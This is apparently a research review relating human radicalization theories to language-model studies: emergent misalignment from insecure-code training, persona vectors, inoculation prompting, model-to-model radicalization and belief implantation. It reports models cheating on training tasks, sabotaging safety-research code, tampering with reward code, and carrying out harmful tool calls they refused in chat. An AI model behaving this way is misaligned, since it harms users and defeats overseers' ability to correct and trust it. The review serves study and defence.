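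At least for GPT-4o, Cummins and colleagues go too far when they also argue that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and told them about an earlier answer that they hadn't given. GPT-4o came to favour the planted answer over its original one in 91% of cases when the prompt called it the model's own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's, and much of the effect came from the word "your".

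This looks a little like self-perception, because the model's answer depends on what it has supposedly done. But the label had this effect without any act behind it, and it was much weaker in newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted a planted answer of its "own" only 12% of the time. (Vaid's cheating agents even copied a teammate's cheat slightly more readily than one labelled as their own.)

GPT-4o may also have learned the choice effect from psychology textbooks. The instruction about free choice is typical of dissonance experiments, as Lehr and colleagues say, and many descriptions of those experiments include the results. Bose shows how much this can matter with a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which other participants all give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never went along with them when the prompt described a group task, but did so 83%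 of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either case.

Matyas and colleagues' simulations also suggest that the effect isn't common to all language models. They had Gemma 2 play participants in classic experiments, including the one with the pegs, and found no attitude change when the model just continued the scene. The human pattern appeared when a series of prompts led the model through the steps of a theory, such as looking for conflicts and resolving them. After a lot of manual adjustment, prompts based on dissonance, self-perception and a third theory, about threats to people's self-image, all reproduced the pattern. So reproducing the human result in a model doesn't show which process produced it.

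A version of the pill experiment could test for dissonance in an open model. Researchers would suppress an activation direction for unease while the model rates Putin. If the extra effect of choice disappeared but the rest of the shift remained, something like discomfort would probably be causing that effect. Until then, learned imitation is the better guess. The slippery slope is still mostly a loose metaphor for what happens within a conversation, because although earlier replies influence later ones, none of these studies tested whether justifying one harmful act makes a worse one easier for a model.

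### Training on bad examples

Training changes the weights, so its effects carry over to new conversations. In the original study of emergent misalignment, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Training on secure code didn't have this effect.

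In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. A judge model scored answers to eight open questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

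The "toxic persona" feature that controls emergent misalignment suggests that such training makes a bad character more active. Wang et al., who found the feature at OpenAI, also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for insecure code or incorrect advice. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Models rewarded for incorrect advice did this on many more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

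Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) used simpler directions. The researchers prompted two small open models to show a trait, such as evil or flattery, and then its opposite, and took the difference between the average activations. When they trained the models on various flawed datasets, movement along a trait's direction correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model later showed the trait. The direction therefore describes the change well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) distinguishes such a description from a cause that researchers can keep out of a model. Chen and colleagues also have some evidence of a cause. When they added the direction to the activations during training, the model acquired less of the trait, apparently because the training no longer had to supply it.

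Cheating is a less artificial example than insecure code, because it arises in ordinary training whenever a task rewards it. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of runs.

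### What an act implies about the character

When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated almost all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Marks and colleagues describe the same effect with insecure code. Training on examples of insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the user's prompt explicitly asks for such code. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

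Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would give the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$. The mixture of characters described earlier can express this. Let $M$ be a malicious character and $A$ the Assistant:

$$\frac{p(M\mid x,y)}{p(A\mid x,y)}=\frac{p(M\mid x)}{p(A\mid x)}\times\frac{p(y\mid x,M)}{p(y\mid x,A)}$$

Suppose that a malicious programmer slips a flaw into half of all ordinary tasks and a helpful one does so in 1%. One flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If the user asks for a flaw, both programmers will supply it perhaps 90% of the time, so the last fraction is 1 and the program says nothing about character. (The figures are invented, and training only roughly follows this rule.)

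On this account, the meaning of an act shapes the persona, because the act itself is the same in both cases. But two simpler explanations are possible. A model asked for insecure code already tends to write it, so training has less to change. The model may also learn to misbehave only when the request is present, which would not show up in the later tests because they omit the request.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training models on insecure code written in response to two different requests. In one, a teacher wants examples for a security class, and in the other, a user says that the flaws will help to rob customers. Both requests should be equally good at getting the model to write insecure code before training, so that training has equally little to change, and researchers should leave both out of the later tests. If only training with the second request makes the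 model worse in general, the meaning of the act must matter.

Research that varies the character in the training data gives the idea some support. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that training a model on a bad character will misalign it more than training it on incorrect content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that data written in character misaligned models more than merely wrong advice did, and that the effect carried over better to other situations.

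### A worse character or a damaged cast

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to portray distinct, consistent characters, which they call persona-model collapse. They had models answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 personas, ten times per question, on a scale from 0 to 5.

The models gave more extreme answers after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. A given persona also answered the same question less consistently. Consistency fell by an average of 75% across four models, but secure code reduced it by 60%, so most of this loss seems to come from the fine-tuning itself. The damage was fairly specific, since none of the models did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o got all 300 answers right on a task that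 only required following instructions.

The personas' average answers moved further apart, by 70% on the researchers' measure, although the word "collapse" suggests that the characters merge. The model seems to have still been able to tell the characters apart but played each of them crudely and erratically, rather than playing one villain in every role. Qwen3's activations support this reading, since they varied along fewer directions from one persona to another after training on insecure code.

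The causal evidence favours a shift to a worse character, rather than collapse, as the main cause of emergent misalignment. Changing the toxic persona feature changes how misaligned a model is, but nobody has tested whether restoring a model's range of characters improves its behaviour. Costa and Vicente think that the shift and the collapse may both happen in the same model. If collapse were the main cause, the comparison with radicalization would be much weaker, because recruits to a violent movement usually acquire a more definite identity, not a less stable one.

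### How close training comes to self-perception

Inoculation prompting resembles the effect of choice on people's beliefs. A person who argues for something under orders doesn't conclude that they believe it, and a model trained to write insecure code on request doesn't become malicious in general. In both cases, the circumstances explain the act, so it reveals little about whoever performed it. This is the central idea of self-perception theory. Dissonance theory fits less well because the explanation doesn't require a conflict or an unpleasant feeling.

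The comparison has limits. People draw conclusions from what they themselves have done, but the model in Betley and colleagues' study only learned to predict insecure code that came from elsewhere. A model that learns to cheat during training is a closer match, because its own attempts earn the reward. Rewards also affect people and models differently. The students who were paid $20 to lie changed their minds less than those who were paid $1, because $20 was enough to explain the lie. In a model's training, a larger reward normally does more to strengthen the behavior that earned it.

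Emergent misalignment also happens without a series of increasingly serious acts. A model goes directly from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested such a series in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on tasks that rewarded flattery, then on ones that rewarded worse forms of cheating, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Finally, they gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It tampered with that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials.

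Training a model on small misdeeds can lead it to commit a larger one that it wasn't trained to commit, though this happened in only about one trial in 700. There is much better evidence that training on such acts can change a model's character more broadly. This is a partial mechanistic counterpart to self-perception in people, because researchers have intervened on the model's changed character and altered its later behaviour.

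## Extreme opinions, harmful actions and the experiments that tried to radicalize models

A slippery slope can lead people to violence before they hold any radical opinions. Much more often, people hold radical opinions and never act on them. McCauley and Moskalenko therefore treat extreme opinion and extreme action as different psychological outcomes, and their two-pyramids model gives each its own levels. The distinction is also useful for language models, because the most direct attempt to radicalize one measured only the model's answers to a questionnaire.

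### Two pyramids

Each pyramid has four levels, with fewer people at each higher one.

| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | People who feel a personal moral duty to take up violence for the cause | Terrorists, who break the law and target civilians |
| Third | Justifiers, who think violence for the cause is justified | Radicals, who break the law for the cause |
| Second | Sympathizers, who believe in the cause but don't justify violence | Activists, who take part in legal politics |
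| Base | Neutral people, who don't care about the cause | Inert people, who do nothing for it |

People can skip levels in either pyramid, going up or down, whereas each floor of Moghaddam's staircase depends on the one below. A man might join a terrorist group out of love for a brother who belongs to it, going straight from the base of the action pyramid to the top without changing his opinions. McCauley and Moskalenko list other motives that can produce radical action without radical ideas, including personal revenge, a taste for risk and status, and a wish to escape personal problems. Groups can have the same effect when they compete with rivals or isolate their members from outsiders.

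The main argument for separating the pyramids is that "ninety-nine percent of those with radical ideas never act". The paper's other figures imply roughly the same proportion. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the US and UK said suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, or about 50,000 adults in each country. Jihadist actors number perhaps in the hundreds, and 500 would equal 1% of the people with that opinion.

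The estimate is rough because it compares two totals without following anyone over time, and some of the people who acted never held the opinion. It also covers everyone who justifies violence. Among people who feel a personal duty to commit it, the share who act may be far higher than one in a hundred, but these figures can't show how high.

Wicker's 1969 review of research on other attitudes also found that they usually had little or no relation to what people did. Similarly, about 45% of college students report having had suicidal thoughts, but 5% ever attempt suicide. Still, opinion and action are somewhat related. Suedfeld, Cross and Logan sorted 15 extremist groups by their record of violence and analysed their websites. Groups that broke the law wrote much like law-abiding activists, while terrorist groups showed a stronger desire for power and less complex thinking than the other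 lawbreakers.

### Attackers who act alone

Lone attackers are a problem for the model. If nobody recruited or pressured them, radical opinion may be the only explanation left for their attacks.

McCauley and Moskalenko divide these attackers into two types. One type is isolated and mentally unwell, like Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. These attackers have a grievance, but loneliness and a desire for status and escape also motivate them, so they fit the model fairly well.

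The other type is harder to fit: normal, socially connected people who feel unusually strong sympathy for victims of injustice. Clayton Waagner decided to use violence against abortion clinics while holding his stillborn granddaughter and thinking of the similar bodies lost to abortion. He later twice shut down clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. In a case like his, opinion seems to have become a sense of duty that led directly to action.

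McCauley and Moskalenko answer that such people are rare and may be cases the model does not cover. They accept that the challenge is real, though, and suggest that outrage at others' suffering is one of several emotions that can lead people to act on their opinions.

They add that a person may hold a radical opinion for a long time before getting a chance to act on it. Humam al-Balawi promoted jihad online for months and did nothing else until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then bombed a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan. They suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions act on them. Software agents differ because their developers supply the means and opportunity in advance.

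### Thirty turns with an influencer

Researchers were already studying extreme opinions in models in 2024, when Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues published *German voter personas can radicalize LLM chatbots via the echo chamber effect* and Ohagi published *Polarization of autonomous generative AI agents under echo chambers*. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear their own views repeated. Later work, such as *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), follows how one agent's influence spreads or fades among many others.

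In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the influencer, to make the beliefs of another copy, the target, more extreme. The researchers built 3,309 personas for the target to play, each from one respondent's answers to the 2024 General Social Survey of American adults. One persona is Yolanda Cruz, a 34-year-old part-time secretary in a large north-eastern city who is slightly conservative and very happy.

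1. The two models chat until the influencer has identified a belief that is important to the target, such as that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being.
2. The target names a related belief. It also looks through ten minor opinions, such as "Violets are more appealing than roses", and picks the one that resonates with it least. The researchers then remove this whole phase from the conversation history.
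3. In the *resonance* condition, the influencer pushes the important belief. In the *persuasion* condition, it pushes the unimportant one. Each condition has a control in which the influencer discusses the same belief neutrally.
4. The conversation lasts 30 turns. Every five turns the target fills in a questionnaire, which the researchers also keep out of the history.

The questionnaire has six measures. The first is the target's rating of how important the belief is. The second is the difference between how warmly it rates the belief's supporters and its opponents. The next two are the money it would pay each month to support the belief and the hours it would spend on it each week. The last two are its willingness to join a protest that might turn violent and its willingness to go to war to defend the belief.

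To compare the two conditions, Seckin and colleagues calculate a difference-in-differences for each measure:

$$\Delta = (R^U - R^C) - (P^U - P^C)$$

Here $R$ is the average answer in the resonance condition and $P$ the average in the persuasion condition. $U$ marks an influencer that pushes the belief by any means it likes, and $C$ marks the neutral control. Suppose that the answers to the war question, on a scale from 1 to 5, came out like this:

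| | Influencer pushes | Influencer is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Important belief | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Unimportant belief | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Pushing raised the answer by 0.9 for the important belief and by 0.4 for the unimportant one, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. The answers after pushing, 3.4 and 1.9, differ by 1.5, but 1.0 of that difference exists without pushing.

In the actual experiment, persuasion raised all six measures above their controls. Its effect on violent protest was small and appeared only after about ten turns. Resonance had a larger effect than persuasion on every measure. Related beliefs moved with the important one, while answers about the unimportant belief stayed low and fairly stable.

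The researchers also gave the influencer seven tactics, such as flattery, emotional support and unverified claims. All seven worked better than the neutral control, but none was best on every measure. Most measures rose sharply at first, then levelled off or fell.

Criticizing opponents led to the strongest commitments to give time and to use violence, but it seemed to produce less hostility towards those opponents. The lower hostility was mostly due to confusion. In 4.3% of the conversations that used this tactic, the target expressed more warmth towards the belief's opponents than towards its supporters, sometimes because the influencer had attacked the belief.

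$\Delta$ was positive from the start of the conversation. Seckin and colleagues think this shows that the targets already cared more about the important belief. But such a preference would affect the resonance condition and its control equally, so the formula should cancel it out. If the first answers came after a few turns, a better explanation is that the influencer had an effect almost immediately.

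### What the target's answers show

All six measures belong to the opinion pyramid. Seckin and colleagues count giving money and time as behavioural commitment, but the target model had neither to give, and its answer led to no payment.

The influencer's instructions also included numbers on the same scales as three of the measures. The influencer was told to rate its feelings at 100 towards supporters and 0 towards opponents, and to give the belief 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month. The neutral influencer's numbers were 50 for both sides, zero hours and $0. The researchers included these numbers to keep the influencer's position from drifting. But a target that copied them from the conversation would look radicalized, and the neutral influencer's numbers may have lowered its target's answers. The questions about importance, protest and war are better evidence because the instructions had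 no matching numbers for them.

Resonance may also have outperformed persuasion because the two were tested with beliefs about different subjects. The important beliefs concerned work, health and family, while the unimportant ones concerned flowers, tea and the weather. A model may use stronger language about work, health and family whether or not its character already held the belief. The unrestricted influencer was also told to reinforce "existing beliefs", an instruction better suited to a belief the target holds than to one it has just ranked last. A fairer comparison would test the same belief on personas that hold it and personas that don't care about it.

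The spread to related beliefs is evidence against the explanation that the target's numbers rise whatever the question, but it doesn't show that the target has a connected system of beliefs. One important belief was that satisfying jobs matter for well-being, and its related belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health. The two beliefs mean nearly the same thing, so after 30 turns of enthusiasm about the first, a model would probably give similar answers about the second.

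Seckin and colleagues checked whether the target's answers were stable by asking the same questions nine times before the influencer began to push. These initial answers varied only modestly. The researchers left it to future work to test whether the later, more extreme answers would survive repeated questions or a counterargument.

The answers might not be stable on other questions. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked several models to pick a side on controversial claims. Llama 3.1 8B changed sides and kept its new position in 87% of trials that used no persuasion tactic, compared with 66–81% of trials that used one. For this model, a changed opinion is weak evidence of successful persuasion without a good control.

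The paper reports that the main results also held in two further open models, though its appendix gives results for only one, Qwen3-8B. This makes it less likely that the results are due only to a quirk of Llama. Both models are small and much less capable than the best current models.

A different wording of the war question gave different results, probably because it triggered the target's safety training. With the published questions, the target sometimes answered that, as an AI, it had no feelings, money or time. Such answers were almost absent early on and rose to 6–8% by the end of the resonance conversations. Removing them did not change the overall pattern.

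Seckin and colleagues suggest that the target's beliefs may have become extreme enough to trigger these answers. The assigned role may also have been fading, as often happens in long conversations. In that case, the character was becoming more extreme while the model was starting to drop it and return to the Assistant. Only the first change looks like radicalization, and it happened to a human character the model had been instructed to play.

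Learned imitation is therefore the best description of the result so far. Training text contains many people who become more heated when someone agrees with them and urges them on, and the target had to write as a person in that position. The researchers didn't intervene on anything inside the target, so the experiment can't show whether a state such as outrage or conviction caused its answers. Still, one model could reliably push another's character towards extreme statements, even about mundane beliefs.

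### When models' words and actions differ

News stories about AI often present opinions as actions. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) covered the experiment on tedious work described earlier and reported that mistreated agents had "turned to Marxism". The only evidence was the agents' writing. Its most distinctive words were "unionize" and "hierarchy", according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026).

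*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measured models' opinions and actions. The models first gave their view on a moral, safety or political question. They also did a task in which each choice implied a view, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. The models then debated the subject with another model or read long texts by political and historical figures, and the researchers repeated both measurements. The table shows how often the opinions and actions changed.

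| Model | Opinion after debate | Action after debate | Opinion after reading | Action after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 41% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 40% | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 18% | 7% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 24% | 12% | 9% |

A long context can change a model's choices as well as its opinions, but the size of one change doesn't reliably predict the size of the other. After a debate, Claude's choices changed more often than its opinions, while DeepSeek's opinions changed almost twice as often as its choices. The figures are totals, so we can't tell whether the two changed in the same cases. Some of the "actions" were only answers about what the model would do, and some answers might have changed anyway if the model had been asked again.

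When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude over ten rounds, their opinions changed early, but their choices kept changing as the conversation went on. The persuasion technique affected the opinions the two models stated but had no detectable effect on their choices. If this pattern holds more widely, the model in Seckin and colleagues' study may have kept changing its behaviour after its questionnaire answers levelled off.

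Jeong and colleagues tested whether agents that change their opinions more easily also change how they work more afterwards. They argued with agents about subjects such as climate engineering, then gave them an unrelated task. Agents spent 56% longer on web research after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. But the change was similar whether or not the agent had accepted the argument, and agents that were easier to persuade didn't reliably change how they worked more than others. Because the tasks were unrelated to the opinions, the study can't show how an agent would act on a subject it had come to hold strong opinions about.

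Role-play makes the connection even less dependable. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) used an economic game in which a player decides how much of $10 to send to a partner, who receives triple the amount and can return some of it. Models first predicted how much different kinds of people would send, then played those people. For Llama 3.1 8B, the typical correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was zero when it made its predictions in dollars. For Gemma 2 27B, it was 0.83. The models were predicting how groups would behave, not making promises in character, but the results are still a reason for caution about the money question in Seckin and colleagues' study, which used the same Llama model.

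Models can also do harmful things while expressing acceptable views. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matching requests in ordinary chat and in a setting with tools, such as one for retrieving patient records. When it had tools, each model carried out in an unsafe way between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that it refused in chat. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

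The models in these tests resemble the people in the two-pyramids model who act without radical ideas, but they did not act out of love or a wish for status. A likely cause is that developers have taught models to refuse mainly in words, and that this training only partly carries over to tool use. Vaid's agents also broke a rule without needing any opinion about it, by copying a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

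Language models can fail to act on their beliefs even when no harm is involved. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model find its way through a small grid with walls and a locked door. The model sometimes reported correctly that a wall blocked its path and walked into the wall anyway. A failure to act on an extreme opinion might therefore be due to incompetence, in which case better models would fail less often.

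### How deeply a model holds a belief

One might expect an opinion that a model picked up in conversation to be too shallow to affect its actions. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, suggest otherwise. They gave models false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F, and used three tests of how deeply the models believed them:

- whether the model uses the belief in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven
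- whether the belief survives scrutiny, including a four-turn debate with a model that argues against it
- whether the model's activations represent the false claim in the same way as claims it takes to be true

The researchers implanted some beliefs through a convincing system prompt and others by training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the false fact as true. Both methods affected what the model did in related tasks. But prompted beliefs often collapsed when the researchers told the model to answer from common sense or when another model argued against them. Trained beliefs usually held, except for glaring falsehoods such as a wrong law of gravity. Having a reasoning model think for longer didn't consistently weaken trained beliefs either.

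The results from the activations were less clear. A standard classifier for true and false statements labeled most implanted claims as true, regardless of how they were implanted. A stricter classifier could still distinguish most of them from real knowledge, and failed only on the most plausible claims that the model had learned from documents.

An opinion acquired in conversation is more like a prompted belief than a trained one, so it may not survive a counterargument or a new conversation. While it lasts, it can still guide what the model does. For example, a moderator agent that has come to regard one side of a dispute as evil could ban the wrong people, even if that belief is shallow and temporary.

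These experiments covered facts, and the researchers note that values may behave differently. It's obvious how to use an oven temperature in a program for an oven, but hatred of an opponent doesn't determine what to do about them. Safety training is also more likely to interfere with a plan to hurt someone than with a bad recipe.

### Fear, cost and opportunity

Most people with radical opinions have good reasons not to act on them. They might die or go to prison, their families would suffer, and they have jobs to go to. They may also not know how to build a bomb. These obstacles probably explain much of the gap between the opinion and action pyramids.

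An agent with tools faces few of these obstacles. Deleting a company's records takes it no more effort than copying them, and it can't go to prison. If it already has access to the records, it has the means and the opportunity to delete them. Al-Balawi spent months waiting, but an agent could act within seconds, at the next step of its task.

Agents face other obstacles. Safety training makes many models refuse harmful requests, though unevenly. Developers can limit an agent's permissions, require a person to approve serious actions, and monitor what it does. Most agents also act only on tasks that someone gives them, so an extreme opinion may never be relevant. Because developers choose most of these obstacles and can remove them, the 99% figure for humans is a poor guide to how often an agent with extreme opinions would act.

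Harm by agents that haven't expressed extreme opinions also matters, because it could be more common. Suppose that an agent could do serious damage in each of 10,000 sessions. In 1% of them it comes to express an extreme opinion, and it then causes damage 20% of the time. In the rest it causes damage 1% of the time, through a failure of the kind that Gupta and colleagues found. The agent would then cause damage in 20 sessions where it had expressed an extreme opinion and in 99 where it hadn't.

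| | Sessions | Chance of damage | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme opinion | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| No extreme opinion | 9,900 | 1% | 99 |

With these invented figures, agents that express an extreme opinion are 20 times as likely to act harmfully, yet 83% of the harmful acts come from agents that never expressed one. A monitor that looked only for extreme statements would miss those acts. Distance from the Assistant persona is a similarly limited warning sign, because the research on it measured harmful answers rather than harmful actions.

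A modified version of Seckin and colleagues' experiment could test whether opinions lead to actions. The target would be the ordinary Assistant, without a human persona, and the belief would be political. After the influencer has finished, the experimenters would copy the conversation several times. In one copy, they would give the Assistant the questionnaire. In the others, they would ask it to moderate a forum where opponents of the belief have posted, and give it a tool that deletes posts. The Assistant could delete posts freely in some of these copies but would need a person's approval in the rest.

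If agents that gave more extreme answers also deleted more of their opponents' harmless posts, then how extreme an agent's stated opinions are would predict how it acts. If they did so only when they could delete posts freely, opportunity would matter as much for agents as McCauley and Moskalenko suspect it does for people.

To test whether the opinion causes the deletions, the researchers could argue against it until the agent's questionnaire answers returned to their starting point, and then reopen the forum. Control agents would hear equally long arguments about something else. If the deletions stopped only after arguments against the opinion, the opinion probably caused them. If they continued after those arguments, the long conversation had changed the agent's actions in a way the questionnaire didn't detect.
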